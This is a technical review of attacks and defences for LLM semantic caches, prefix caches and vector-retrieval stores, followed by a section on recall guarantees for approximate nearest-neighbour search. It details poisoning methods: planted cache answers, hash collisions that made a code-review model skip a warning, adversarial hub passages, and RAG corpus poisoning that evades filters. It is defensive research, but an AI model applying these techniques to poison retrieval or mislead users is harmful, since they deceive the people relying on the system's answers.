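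Answer length also matters. With BGE-large, about 95% of the planted answers were at least 0.37 from the genuine ones, which corresponds to a C of about 0.81. If each omitted token could reduce the difference by 1% (ε = 0.99), a 20-token window would cover answers of up to 39 tokens, and many chatbot answers are far longer. Liang and colleagues found that the first 20 tokens usually kept nearly all of the difference, with an average ratio between 0.93 and 1.01. But that average excludes more than half of the pairs they collected, because at least one answer in each was no longer than 20 tokens, and the answers in the remaining pairs may still have been fairly short.

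The theorem doesn't cover a false answer that closely resembles the true one, and Liang and colleagues give two examples of such answers. One planted answer, that the capital of Australia is Sydney, has a similarity of 0.824 to the beginning of the genuine answer. The other, that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level, has a similarity of 0.827. Liang and colleagues point out that honest answers score higher, at 0.969 and 0.952. But both false answers are well above the threshold of 0.70, and both questions match the stored ones, so LaCache with its default settings would return the false answers.

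Raising the threshold to 0.85 would reject both, but it would also reject many honest hits, which averaged only 0.870 in the main test. Liang and colleagues argue that such subtle misinformation is harder to plant and of limited value to an attacker. This seems too optimistic, since changing one digit in a medicine dose or a bank's telephone number could do serious harm and would barely alter the embedding.

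### Attacks designed to beat LaCache

Liang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. It searched for a message x* that maximised the sum of three similarities:

sim(x*, x) + λ₁ · sim(f_k(x*), f_k(x)) + λ₂ · sim(f_k(x*), y*)

Here x is the victim's question and f_k gives the first k tokens of the model's answer. The first term makes the messages match, the second makes the answers begin alike, and the third keeps the attacker's intended answer. Both weights were 1. The second and third terms conflict when the intended answer differs greatly from the genuine one.

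The test started with 200 planted messages for each attack, all of which had already produced the intended answer. Of the messages based on CacheAttack, 13 matched the victim's question and none passed the second check. Of those based on an instruction to ignore the question, 137 matched and 4 also passed the second check, a success rate of 2% of the original 200. Zero successes in 200 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

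These results are encouraging, but the attack was probably not the strongest possible. It used stand-ins for the answers during the search and generated the model's real answer only afterwards, so the search could not directly measure which changes improved the beginning of that answer. The adaptive version of CacheAttack also matched only 6.5% of the time at the first step, compared with 80% for the ordinary version. A better attack might recover those matches, although the second and third terms would still conflict. In a separate test outside the theorem's assumptions, planted answers that turned harmful only late succeeded in 17% of all attempts.

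An attacker can also try many messages. Liang and colleagues estimate that one ordinary planted message gets past LaCache about 0.5% of the time, and that an attacker would need roughly 125 to 164 messages for an even chance that at least one succeeds. They expect rate limits and duplicate checks to detect that many. But Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread messages over several accounts. The estimate also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If some target questions are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, an attacker who picks an easy one will need far fewer messages.

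One variation looked good only because the attacker didn't know about it. To save computing time, Liang and colleagues tried running the second check only when the similarity of the two questions was below 0.90. This kept 98.2% of honest hits instead of 92.8%, and still let through fewer than 1% of planted entries. But the attacks had stopped searching at a similarity of 0.85. An attacker who knew the rule would keep searching until the similarity passed 0.90, and the cache would then skip the check. Wu, Wang and colleagues had already reached an average similarity of 0.94 in their white-box attack. Liang and colleagues chose the safer option of checking every hit.

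An operator can make the second check stricter by requiring the beginnings to match under several embedding models. With four models, direct instructions and false background passages succeeded a quarter to half as often as with one, while honest hits fell from 91% to 86%. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them lowers the attacker's chances much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

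### What does the extra check cost?

LaCache is slower than an ordinary cache because it has to generate and check 20 new tokens for every match. This took 108.5 milliseconds on two H100 graphics processors. Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model verifies them all in one step, reduced the time to 68.6 milliseconds. A separate draft model reduced it to 50.0 milliseconds but needed extra memory. For comparison, the language-model judge took 151.6 milliseconds, and the two perplexity checks took about 10 milliseconds or less.

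LaCache keeps most of the savings from caching when answers are long. Liang and colleagues estimate that it keeps 86% of an ordinary cache's savings if half the questions match and each answer has 256 tokens. Their estimate assumes that every match passes the second check. If 7.2% of honest matches fail it, as in their main test, the share drops to about 79%. With 32-token answers and only one question in ten matching, LaCache takes slightly more work than having no cache, because generating 20 tokens is most of the work of producing such a short answer.

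Honest questions also hit the cache less often when the model's wording varies. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model choose its words more randomly, 87.9% of honest questions still hit. When users asked the same question in different conversational settings, 87.7% did. An operator could recover the lost hits by lowering the second threshold, but this would also make it easier for planted answers to pass.

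### Would exact matching solve the problem?

Exact matching stops both attacks from the previous section, but it gives up the main benefit of a semantic cache. With exact matching, the three rewordings of "what's github" in GPTCache's guide would each have needed a model call.

Even exact matching is safe only if different inputs always get different keys. Most exact-match caches turn each input into a string of bytes (serialisation) and use a short hash of those bytes as the key, without comparing the inputs themselves. Wu, Ying and colleagues found mistakes in both steps in widely used software for running language models.

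One mistake was using a weak hash. The prefix cache in the program vLLM saves the model's calculations for the opening of a prompt so that other prompts with the same opening can reuse them. It divides the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a key that depends on its tokens and the previous block's key. The tested version computed the keys with Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but wasn't designed to resist deliberate collisions. From Python 3.12 onwards, the calculation starts from the same value on every machine, so an attacker can find collisions in advance. Finding them took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost around $0.05.

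Wu, Ying and colleagues used such a collision against a model that reviewed code for security problems. When they sent dangerous code on its own, the model warned about a suspicious package. They then sent harmless code whose key collided with the dangerous code's key, and then the dangerous code again. The model reused the calculations for the harmless code and gave no warning about the package.

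The other mistake was lossy serialisation, which leaves out information that distinguishes two inputs. For images, vLLM hashed the pixel values but not the width and height, so a 2×3 image and a 3×2 image with the same six pixel values got the same key. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested this with a model that screened out pictures of dogs. They changed a dog picture's dimensions until it was unrecognisable. The model detected no dog in it, and the cache stored the processed image. When they sent the original picture, the cache returned the distorted version's data, and the model again detected no dog.

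A stronger hash wouldn't have helped with the dog picture. vLLM already hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash function, but the two pictures had become identical before hashing. The same can happen with text, because some tokenisers replace every unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, so two different words can become identical sequences of tokens.

Wu, Ying and colleagues reported these problems to the developers, several of whom adopted their suggested fixes:

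| Weakness | Fix | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable hash | Add a secret random number | vLLM (as an option), AIBrix |
| Weak hash | Use SHA-256, a cryptographic hash | vLLM (as an option) |
| Missing image dimensions and colour information | Convert images to a standard format and include their shape in the key | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM |
| Misleading semantic matches | Let a language model filter hits | GPTCache |

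The fixes for exact matching add little computation. SHA-256 adds about 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most 0.2 milliseconds for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The secret random number adds no measurable work, and Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that it raises the cost of finding a collision to about $88 million. The secret protects an exact-match cache far better than a salt protects a semantic cache, because changing the secret changes every exact-match key unpredictably, while similar inputs to a salted semantic cache still get similar keys. Since vLLM offered both hash fixes as options, an operator has to check that one of them is switched on.

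The key of an exact-match chatbot cache must also include everything that affects the answer. If the key contained only the latest question, an attacker could mislead the model earlier in the conversation and then ask a common question. The cache would store the resulting answer and return it to the next person who asked the question in the same words. Adding the conversation so far to the key would prevent this, but two users would then share an answer only if their conversations were identical up to that point.

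## Can one stored entry be returned for many unrelated queries?

A cache returns a planted answer to people who ask roughly the question the attacker anticipated. An attacker who can add entries to a retriever's store may instead want a single passage or image that the retriever returns for thousands of questions on different subjects.

An entry's k-occurrence is the number of queries that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Each query returns k results, so m queries return mk results in total, and the average k-occurrence in a store of n entries is mk/n. With 10,000 queries, 10,000 entries and k = 10, the average is 10, however the embeddings are arranged. An entry returned for thousands of those queries is a hub. Because the total number of results is fixed, hubs reduce how often other entries are returned.

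### Hubs without an attacker

Engineers had run into hubs in music search, speech recognition and fingerprint identification before anyone explained them well. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, traced them to the number of dimensions. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each one appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. In three dimensions, the counts looked much as they would if neighbours had been assigned at random. In 100 dimensions, a few points were near neighbours of a great many others. The skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, rose from 0.12 to 5.4 for points spread evenly through a cube and to 19.2 for normally distributed points, which had also started at 0.12.

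The hubs were the points closest to the centre of the data. With normally distributed data in d dimensions, a point's distance from the centre averages about √d, but the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.7. In 100 dimensions, nearly all the points therefore lie in a thin shell about 10 from the centre, with a few slightly further in. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre than average is nearer to the rest of the data than a typical point is, by about 0.6 in three dimensions and by almost 1 in 100 dimensions, while the spread of the distances hardly changes. A query's five nearest neighbours out of 10,000 come from the extreme low end of its distances, so a point that is slightly closer on average is much more likely to be among them. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, this difference in average distance keeps growing as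 dimensions are added.

The same effect produces antihubs, points far from the centre that appear on few or no nearest-neighbour lists. Almost no search returns a stored document whose embedding is an antihub.

Skewness is less extreme in real data, partly because the features depend on one another. Across 50 datasets, it correlated more strongly with the number of dimensions in which the data actually varied (0.80) than with the total number of dimensions (0.62). Real data also form clusters, and hubs tended to lie near the cluster centres.

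Cosine distance on normally distributed data was an exception and produced no hubs. Cosine distance ignores how far a point is from the origin, and these points were spread evenly in all directions, so no direction was central. Embedding models rarely spread their outputs so evenly, so an attacker usually has a central direction to target.

### Making a hub on purpose

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed how to do this with text. The attacker collects a sample of queries Q and searches for a passage a that maximises the average similarity

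(1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q)·E_p(a)

where E_q and E_p are the models that embed queries and passages. Because the inner product is linear, this average equals c·E_p(a), where c is the mean of the query embeddings. The attacker can therefore compute c once and aim at a single point, whatever the number of queries.

For text, the attacker searches by swapping tokens, much as CacheAttack does. Images are easier because the attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. If the queries are too varied for one item to match them all, the attacker groups them with k-means, a standard clustering method, and makes one item per group.

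The item also works on queries the attacker has never seen, because a sample of queries gives a good estimate of their centre. If every query embedding has length 1 and two random queries have an average cosine similarity of ρ, the mean of all the queries has length √ρ, and its average cosine similarity to them is also √ρ. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) studied ImageBind, a model that places text, images and sound in one embedding space. Random text queries had an average similarity of 0.219 to each other, so the formula predicts that the centre's average similarity to them is 0.47, close to the measured 0.454.

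Photographs had an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own captions, so an image placed at the centre would often score higher than the right photograph. The images that Zhang, Suya and colleagues made didn't quite reach the centre, but their average similarity to the queries was still 0.392.

With a sample of n queries, the estimated centre has an average similarity to new queries of roughly

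ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For ρ = 0.219, this gives 0.40 with 10 queries, 0.46 with 100 and 0.47 with an unlimited number. A sample of 100 is therefore almost as good as an unlimited number, and in the experiments success levelled off at about that size. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues assumed an attacker with a complete training set of queries, which for one of their datasets meant about 133,000 questions.

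The calculation assumes that later queries resemble the sample. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues aimed the hub at the centre of captions from a video collection instead, it ranked first for 35.8% of photograph captions. With queries from a dataset of bird species, it ranked first for only 4.8%.

A semantic cache is less exposed to this kind of hub, because a similarity of 0.392 can rank first but is far below a threshold of 0.8.

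### One question, one subject or every question

Attacks on a retriever differ greatly in how many questions they cover. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) targets one question at a time. With five planted texts per question in a store of millions, the language model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduces this to one text per question. The attacker still has to plant more texts to cover more questions, and has to know the questions in advance.

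In *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that real attackers would more often target a subject, such as a public figure or a product, without knowing how people will phrase their questions. Their attack, GASLITE, keeps the attacker's message at the start of the passage and optimises only the text after it. They tested nine embedding models on a store of 8.8 million passages. For each of eight subjects, they used half the queries to make the attack passages and the other half to test them. *TROPT* (2026) repeated the experiment on one subject with two models. It also includes a version for proprietary embedding models that needs only access to the provider's API.

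| Attack | Target | Store | Planted items | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | One known question | Millions of texts | 5 per question | Chosen answer given 90% of the time |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | One known question | 8.8 million passages | 1 | First result every time, on all nine models |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | New questions on one subject | 8.8 million passages | 10 | In the top 10 for over half the questions, on six of nine models |
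| *TROPT* | New questions on one subject | 8 million passages | 10 | In the top results for 72–76% of questions |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | New questions on any subject | 8.8 million passages | 100 | In the top 10 for 5–20% of questions, on most models |
| Zhong and colleagues | New questions on any subject | 2.7 million passages | 50 | In the top 20 for 18.8–99.4% of questions, depending on the model |
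| Zhang, Suya and colleagues | Captions of any kind | 5,000 images | 1 | First result for 85.1% of captions |

The experiments by Ben-Tov and Sharif, Zhong and colleagues, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues shown here were all white-box.

The test in the last row used 25,000 captions and 5,000 images, so an image would come first for five captions on average. The strongest natural hub came first for 102, and the planted image for more than 21,000. The attack changed the planted image's pixels by at most 16/255, so the image could still show whatever the attacker wanted to advertise. The planted image usually pushed the right photograph down only one place, so the right photograph still appeared in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, compared with 81.0% before the attack.

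Image-to-image search was harder to disrupt than text-to-image search. In ImageBind's space, the planted image came first for 5.5% of queries, even in a store of only 200 bird photographs. Photographs in that space are already fairly similar to one another, so an image planted at their centre has to outrank close matches. A random image and a random text have a similarity of only 0.014, so few ordinary images outrank one planted at the centre of the captions when the query is text.

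Retrieving a planted passage doesn't always change the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten passages disparaging the character Harry Potter to the text of the seven books, then loaded it all into OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves passages for a language model. They had optimised the passages on a different collection of questions. The passages reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions, but only 35% of the answers became negative.

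In a second trial, ten passages were added to a collection of 8.8 million others. Each combined the same advertisement for an invented phone brand with optimised text. The brand appeared in the top ten results for 76.2% of new questions about buying a phone, close to the iPhone's 75.0%. Ten copies of the advertisement without the optimised text had never appeared in the top ten.

### Why results for general questions vary so much

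The 99.4% in Zhong and colleagues' results comes from Contriever, an unusually vulnerable embedding model. A single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test questions with Contriever, but for only 1.0% with another model, ANCE. ANCE's figure rose to 34.3% with 50 passages, and with 500 passages every model returned one for at least half the questions.

Contriever ranks passages by inner product, so an attacker can raise a passage's score for many questions at once by making its embedding vector longer. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-question tests with Contriever, the optimised passages scored 3.45 on average, more than twice the score of passages that only repeated the question. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and the models that use it were generally harder to attack.

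Models that use cosine similarity also differ in how easily they can be attacked. E5 gives high similarities even to unrelated texts. The average similarity between the attacker's unoptimised messages and the test questions was 0.685 for E5 and 0.016 for MiniLM. E5 was consistently easier to attack, as one would expect if its queries occupy a narrow region that a few passages can cover. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a correlation that future work should test, since the models also differ in other ways.

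Some of the gap between the two text studies comes from what the attacker is assumed to control. Zhong and colleagues' method chooses tokens, but an attacker who publishes a web page can supply only text. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, and the passage may then no longer match the queries. GASLITE discards any candidate that changes in this conversion. When Ben-Tov and Sharif reran Zhong and colleagues' method with real text, its passages reached the top ten for less than 6% of general questions.

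Better text optimisation wouldn't help the attacker much more. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how successful the attack would be if each planted passage had an embedding exactly at the centre of its group of questions. In the tests on single subjects, GASLITE already achieved most of that success. For general questions, an attacker would have to plant more passages to do better.

### Does a larger store help?

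In a larger store, each query has more good matches, so a single central entry is less often the nearest. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) measured how often the centre of a set of embeddings was closer to a query than any stored entry was. For the centre of the whole store, this happened often in small stores and less often as they grew. The 85.1% figure from a store of 5,000 images may therefore not hold for a store of millions.

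The centres of small clusters kept their advantage. With about 100 entries per cluster, each centre was closer than any stored entry to more than 84% of points by Euclidean distance and more than 74% by cosine, whatever the size of the store. Results for new queries were similar. According to the paper's abstract, the region near the centre is almost empty in practice, and planted vectors appeared in up to 99.85% of top-ten results.

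But planting one entry for every 100 in a store of 8.8 million passages would mean adding about 88,000, whereas GASLITE needed only ten to target one subject. An attacker who wants to reach every user of a large store therefore has to add so many entries that the operator may notice, which an attacker targeting one subject does not have to do.

### Without access to the embedding model

Hubs transfer poorly between different kinds of models. Zhong and colleagues optimised passages for one model, and these succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a close relative of that model and never on other families. Zhang, Suya and colleagues optimised an image on three models at once and tested it on a fourth. When the fourth was ImageBind, the image ranked first for 76.9% of captions, but one of the three models was OpenCLIP-ViT, which has the same core image encoder. For the two test models with no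 such relative among the three, the image ranked first for 0.2% of captions or less.

They also attacked a demonstration image search from the vector-database company Pinecone, guessing that its private model resembled OpenCLIP-ViT. The planted image appeared in the top five for 31.7% of queries, compared with 2.5% for a random image, since the store held only 200 images. An attacker who can't guess the model can query it repeatedly and keep the changes to the image that help, but 100,000 queries produced an image that came first for at most 5.0% of captions. Most of these success rates are low, but an operator who uses a popular public model can't rely on them being that low.

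### Filtering odd passages

Zhong and colleagues' adversarial passages had unusually long embeddings, which made them detectable. Shortening every embedding longer than 1.75 to that length cut the attack's success on Contriever from 99.4% to 0.6%. It also lowered the share of ordinary questions with a correct passage in the top 20 from 56.7% to 53.4%.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a related filter, which removes any passage whose embedding is longer than that of every genuine passage. They then added a length penalty to their attack. The adapted passages got past the filter and reached the top ten for 9.6% of new questions on one subject. On the undefended model, a single passage had reached the top ten for every such question, so the filter still removed most of the threat, although they describe the result as a bypass. The filter doesn't help a model that uses cosine similarity, which ignores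 embedding length.

Optimised text also tends to be gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch. Ben-Tov and Sharif evaded such a filter in attacks on E5, either by rewarding fluent wording or by shortening the optimised part from 100 tokens to 10. Both versions kept most of the attack's success, but the filter's threshold was lenient because it had to accept every genuine passage.

For images, the equivalent is to blur, compress or slightly distort each picture before embedding it. These changes lowered the share of ordinary searches that returned the right result first by 14.1% on average. When the attacker included the same changes in the optimisation, the hub still came first for 24.6% of captions.

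### Looking for the hubs themselves

An operator can run a sample of queries and flag entries that come back too often. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that does this. The scanner counts how often each entry is returned and scores the entry by how far its count lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a count from the median).

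The median matters because a large hub distorts the average. Suppose ten entries have counts between 8 and 12 and an eleventh has 4,000. The average is then 373 and the standard deviation about 1,150, so the hub is only about three standard deviations above average. With a median of 10 and a typical deviation of 1, its score is nearly 4,000. In a very large store, this score can't be calculated. 10,000 sample queries with k = 10 can return at most 100,000 different entries, so most counts are 0, and the median and typical deviation are too. A universal hub would still be obvious from its raw count.

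A hub aimed at one subject is harder to find. Zhang, Suya and colleagues made images meant to be retrieved for every caption containing a particular word. On average, an image reached the top ten results for 61.7% of those captions, but for only 0.7% of all captions. Habler's scanner therefore also searches within separate subject areas. It checks whether an entry appears for queries from many different clusters, and whether it keeps appearing when the queries change slightly. The operator still has to include the attacked subject among the areas searched.

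Instead of removing hubs, querybank normalisation lowers their scores. It keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which entries they retrieve. When one of those entries comes first for a new query with similarity s, the method replaces its score with

exp(βs) / Σ_i exp(βp_i)

where the p_i are the entry's similarities to its closest queries in the bank, and β sets the strength of the correction. An entry that is just as close to many other queries loses most of its score.

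| Planted image | First result, no defence | First result, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at all captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Aimed at captions containing one word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Aimed at one cluster of captions | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The percentages in the last two rows cover only the targeted captions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues explain that the correction hardly applies to these captions because they differ from the typical queries in the bank. The attacker hadn't prepared for the defence, and the researchers left adaptive attacks to future work.

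The 100% figure is probably too high for unseen queries, because each image seems to have been optimised on the same captions later used to test it. But even when the images were made from other datasets' captions on similar subjects, they ranked first for 72% to 97% of the targeted captions without the defence.

Normalisation also doesn't correct for a new hub until the operator recalculates which entries the bank retrieves, and doing this after every addition takes a lot of computation in a large store. With a version more than 100 times faster, the universal hub appeared in the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% with the full version.

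### Adding keywords or a second model

Keyword search resists universal hubs well because a short passage can't contain the rare words of thousands of different questions. Zhong and colleagues tried to attack BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Their attack could do no better than repeat one common word, and none of the 50 planted passages succeeded on any query. Passages made for Contriever didn't work against BM25 either.

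Combining embedding search with keyword search can push down a hub, an entry returned for many unrelated queries. One common method gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears on and adds the scores. A hub that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the keyword list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A passage ranked 20th on both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, so it ranks higher. A system that instead takes the top five from each list would still return the hub.

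Keyword search gives much less protection when the attacker targets one question or subject, because a planted passage can include words likely to appear in the query. Learned versions of keyword search may not share BM25's resistance. *VerTox* (2026) tested SPLADE, a neural model that assigns weights to words, and found that its rankings deteriorated severely when an attacker generated planted documents from the top results for each query.

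A reranker, a second model that rescores the candidates as GPTCache's does, should easily reject a hub that is irrelevant to the question. A planted passage about the right subject is harder to reject. In *VerTox*'s tests, the language-model reranker RankLLaMA did slightly better than the other systems, but its results declined similarly as the number of planted documents rose to ten. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes an attack designed for systems that split documents into chunks and rerank them. The attack makes each planted passage understandable on its own and optimises it for several wordings of the question.

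If the first search returns ten candidates, ten planted passages could fill the list and leave the reranker no genuine passages to choose from. If it returns 100, at least 90 places remain for genuine passages.

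## When does a fast search miss the true nearest neighbour?

An approximate index searches only part of the store, so it can miss an entry it should have returned. Such a miss can do harm, just as returning a planted entry does.

### Stopping too early, or looking in the wrong cluster

A graph search follows links towards the query and keeps a list of the closest entries found so far. It explores the links of each entry on the list and stops when the list has no unexplored entries.

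Suppose a graph search keeps a list of the closest entries it has found and explores their links, nearest first. It starts at entry A, at distance 5 from the query. A links to B, at distance 3, and to E, at distance 6. B links to C and D, at distances 4 and 4.5, which link to no new entries. The true nearest neighbour is at distance 1, but only E links to it. If the list holds four entries, B, C, D and A fill it, E drops off, and the search returns B. If it holds five, the search explores E and finds the true nearest neighbour. In HNSW, a widely used graph index, the operator sets the length of this list. A longer list makes such misses rarer but slows every search.

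A clustering index can miss a neighbour that lies just across a cluster boundary. Suppose two clusters have centres at (0,0) and (10,0). Each entry belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, so the boundary is the line x = 5. A query at (4.8, 0) is only 0.3 away from an entry at (5.1, 0), but the boundary separates them. If the index searches only the query's cluster, it misses that entry and may return one several units away. Searching more clusters makes such misses less likely but takes longer.

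### Queries far from the stored data

Both kinds of miss become more likely when the query is far from everything in the store. Suppose the entries fill a disc of radius 10 around the origin. For a query at (0,10), on the edge of the disc, an entry at (0,9) is 1 away, while entries at (4,9.1) and (−4,9.1) are both 4.1 away. If the query moves out to (0,100), the three distances become 91.00, 90.99 and 90.99. The entry that was nearest of the three is now the farthest, and the two nearer ones are 8 apart.

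When a query is far from the stored entries, its nearest neighbours can be scattered along one side of the store. They may belong to many clusters, so searching only the closest few clusters finds only some of them. A graph links entries that are close to each other, so a search that finds one of the query's neighbours may not reach the others.

Text queries over image embeddings have this problem. If two photographs in ImageBind's space each had the average caption similarity of 0.311 to the same query, their similarity to each other could be as low as −0.81, by the formula used earlier for cache thresholds. If each had a similarity of 0.9 to the query, their similarity to each other would be at least 0.62.

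Many indexes also compress their entries and estimate distances from the compressed versions. Jääsaari and colleagues point out that compression fitted to the stored data can give larger errors for queries from a different distribution, and these errors may lead a graph search along less useful paths.

The VIBE benchmark compared how many queries per second each index could answer while keeping an average recall of at least 95%. On a million images from the LAION collection, every index shown was slower for text queries than for image queries. The text queries were about 29 times as far from the images as two samples of the images were from each other, measured by the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of embeddings.

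The shift was larger still in two tests based on attention, the calculation a language model uses to weight earlier parts of a text at each point. The model computes a "key" for each token and compares it with a "query" from the current position. With a long text, it can save time by searching for the keys that have the largest inner products with the query instead of using them all. But the model computes keys and queries differently, so they occupy different regions of the space. Jääsaari and colleagues took one test set from a Llama model reading *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and another from a Yi model reading *Pride and Prejudice*. Two graph indexes, Glass and hnswlib, stayed below 50% average recall on these sets at every setting tested. Plain clustering did better, and also beat clustering methods that relied on compression fitted to the keys.

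Low recall doesn't necessarily ruin the model's output. For attention, the error in the final calculation matters, and missing a few keys may add little to that error if they have little weight.

### Building the index with real queries

The indexes that reached the highest recall on the attention tests all used a sample of real queries during construction. One of them, RoarGraph, uses the sample to build its graph, so it can link two images that are near the same caption even if the images are far from each other.

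*LoRANN* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and Roos, 2024) instead uses sample queries to improve the score estimates within each cluster. Its index still sends each query to the clusters with the closest centres. In each cluster, it estimates the entries' scores with a small linear model trained on the sample queries that reached that cluster, so the estimates are most accurate for the kinds of query that people send. At its usual size, the model needs about 57,000 multiplications to score 1,000 entries of 768 dimensions, while exact scoring takes 768,000. This approach improves poor estimates, but it can't recover a neighbour in a cluster that the index never searched.

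Query samples helped much less in ordinary retrieval. On VIBE's text and text-to-image tests, the shift slowed the best general-purpose indexes, but they were still faster than indexes built for shifted queries. Jääsaari and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose programs may simply be better optimised. An operator searching images with text queries should therefore test a good general-purpose index before switching to a specialised one. The case for a specialised index is much stronger for attention.

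### What an average hides

An average recall of 95% can mean that 90 of 100 queries have a recall of 100% and the other 10 have only 50%. Most of the losses occur on hard queries, whose nearest neighbours are not much closer than a typical entry. Jääsaari and colleagues tuned several indexes to an average recall of at least 90%, then looked at the 100 hardest of 1,000 queries. On these, Glass had an average recall of 81% for scientific abstracts and 83% for photographs of landmarks, while LoRANN had 73% and 77%. Both had nearly 100% on the easiest 100 queries. The gap was smaller for SymphonyQG, a graph index like Glass, so an operator can reduce the problem somewhat by choosing a different index.

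Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned three common indexes to an average recall of 0.99. With k = 100, between 5.0% and 19.2% of queries fell below 0.99, which is fewer than random misses would produce. An average recall of 0.99 means an average of one missed neighbour per query, and if the misses fell at random, about 26% of queries would have two or more, putting them below 0.99.

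The results were much worse when the tuning queries didn't resemble the real ones. An operator with no log of past queries has to tune the index using stored entries as queries. When Loh and Lee did this and then sent real text queries, 51.4% to 99.6% of them had recall below 0.99. On the LAION images with k = 10, one clustering index had an average recall of only 0.37, and 60% of queries got fewer than half of their true neighbours. Tuning with 1,000 real queries instead reduced the share below 0.99 to between 4.5% and 18.7%, about the same as for queries that resembled the stored data. Those figures cover only the cases where tuning could reach the target. On LAION with k = 100, HNSW couldn't reach it even at its highest setting.

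Changes to the store can also reduce a tuned index's recall. Loh and Lee built indexes on half of a Yandex image collection, then added 10% new images and deleted the oldest 10%, five times. For the clustering index, the share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3%. The share fell in other tests, which added new groups of entries without deleting any.

Some systems adapt the search to each query. DARTH, for example, predicts the search's current recall and stops when the prediction reaches the target. This saves time on easy queries, but it doesn't guarantee the target recall, because the prediction can be wrong. Loh and Lee tested Quake, which similarly chooses how many clusters to search for each query. In the Yandex test, the share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 7.9% to 17.5%, and the worst query's recall fell from 0.73 to 0.42.

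### A guarantee for every query

Loh and Lee propose an index, PQR-Search, that lets the operator choose a target recall τ and a failure probability δ. For every query, it guarantees that

Pr[recall < τ] ≤ δ

The probability comes from a random rotation inside the index, so the guarantee holds for any queries and entries chosen without knowledge of the rotation. The operator must therefore keep the random seed secret.

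The method works as follows:

1. The index groups the entries into clusters. For each entry, it takes the direction from the cluster's centre to the entry, rotates it, and stores the sign of each coordinate. This takes one bit per dimension.
2. When a query arrives, the index computes the exact distance to every entry in the two closest clusters. The k-th smallest of these distances is a radius r that must contain the true k nearest neighbours.
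3. The index checks the entries in all the other clusters. It uses the stored bits to estimate whether each one could lie within r, and discards those that appear too far away.
4. It computes exact distances for the remaining entries and returns the k closest.

An ordinary clustering index would skip the other clusters. PQR-Search checks the bits in all of them, which takes little compute, and typically needs exact distances for only 0.17% of the store.

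The third step is the only one that can lose a true neighbour. Let x be the entry's distance from its cluster's centre, y the query's distance from the same centre, and ρ the cosine of the angle between the two directions. By the law of cosines, the entry lies within r of the query exactly when ρ is at least

θ = (x² + y² − r²)/(2xy)

The index has only an estimate of ρ, written ρ̂, so it discards the entry if

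ρ̂ + κε < θ

Here κ is the typical size of the error for that entry, and ε sets how large an error to allow for. A random rotation makes the error follow a known distribution for any data, so Loh and Lee can choose ε so that the chance of discarding any one true neighbour is at most a small number β.

Suppose k is 10, the target recall is 0.9 and δ is 1%. A query can then lose one neighbour and still meet the target. If β is 0.002, a query loses at most 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 neighbours on average, so the chance of losing two or more is at most 0.02/2, or 1%. In general, if a query can lose m neighbours and still meet the target, β is δ(m + 1)/k.

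In Loh and Lee's main tests of this guarantee, only 45 of 4,176,000 searches missed the target, far fewer than it allows. They also built artificial data to bring the failure rate close to the allowed maximum. With δ set to 1%, 0.95% to 0.97% of those searches failed, so their tests could detect failures.

However, a failure can persist because all searches use the same rotation. A query that fails once may keep failing until the operator draws a new rotation and recomputes the bits for every entry.

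### What the guarantee costs

PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long per query on average as HNSW tuned to an average recall of 0.99, but the ratio varied widely between datasets. With k = 10, PQR-Search was faster on LAION, taking 3.57 milliseconds compared with 9.60 for HNSW, but slower on a collection of 8.8 million text passages, taking 8.86 milliseconds compared with 0.22.

HNSW had an easier target in that comparison, because only its average had to be high. Loh and Lee therefore also tuned the other indexes so that no more than 1% of the calibration queries fell below 0.99. They did this in eight tests, using k = 10 and k = 100 on each of four image collections whose queries differed from the stored entries. They tested RoarGraph on three of the collections.

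| Index | Met the target on calibration queries | Failed it on test queries | Time per query, relative to PQR-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNSW, 32 links per entry | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5.4 times |
| HNSW, 64 links per entry | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6.7 times |
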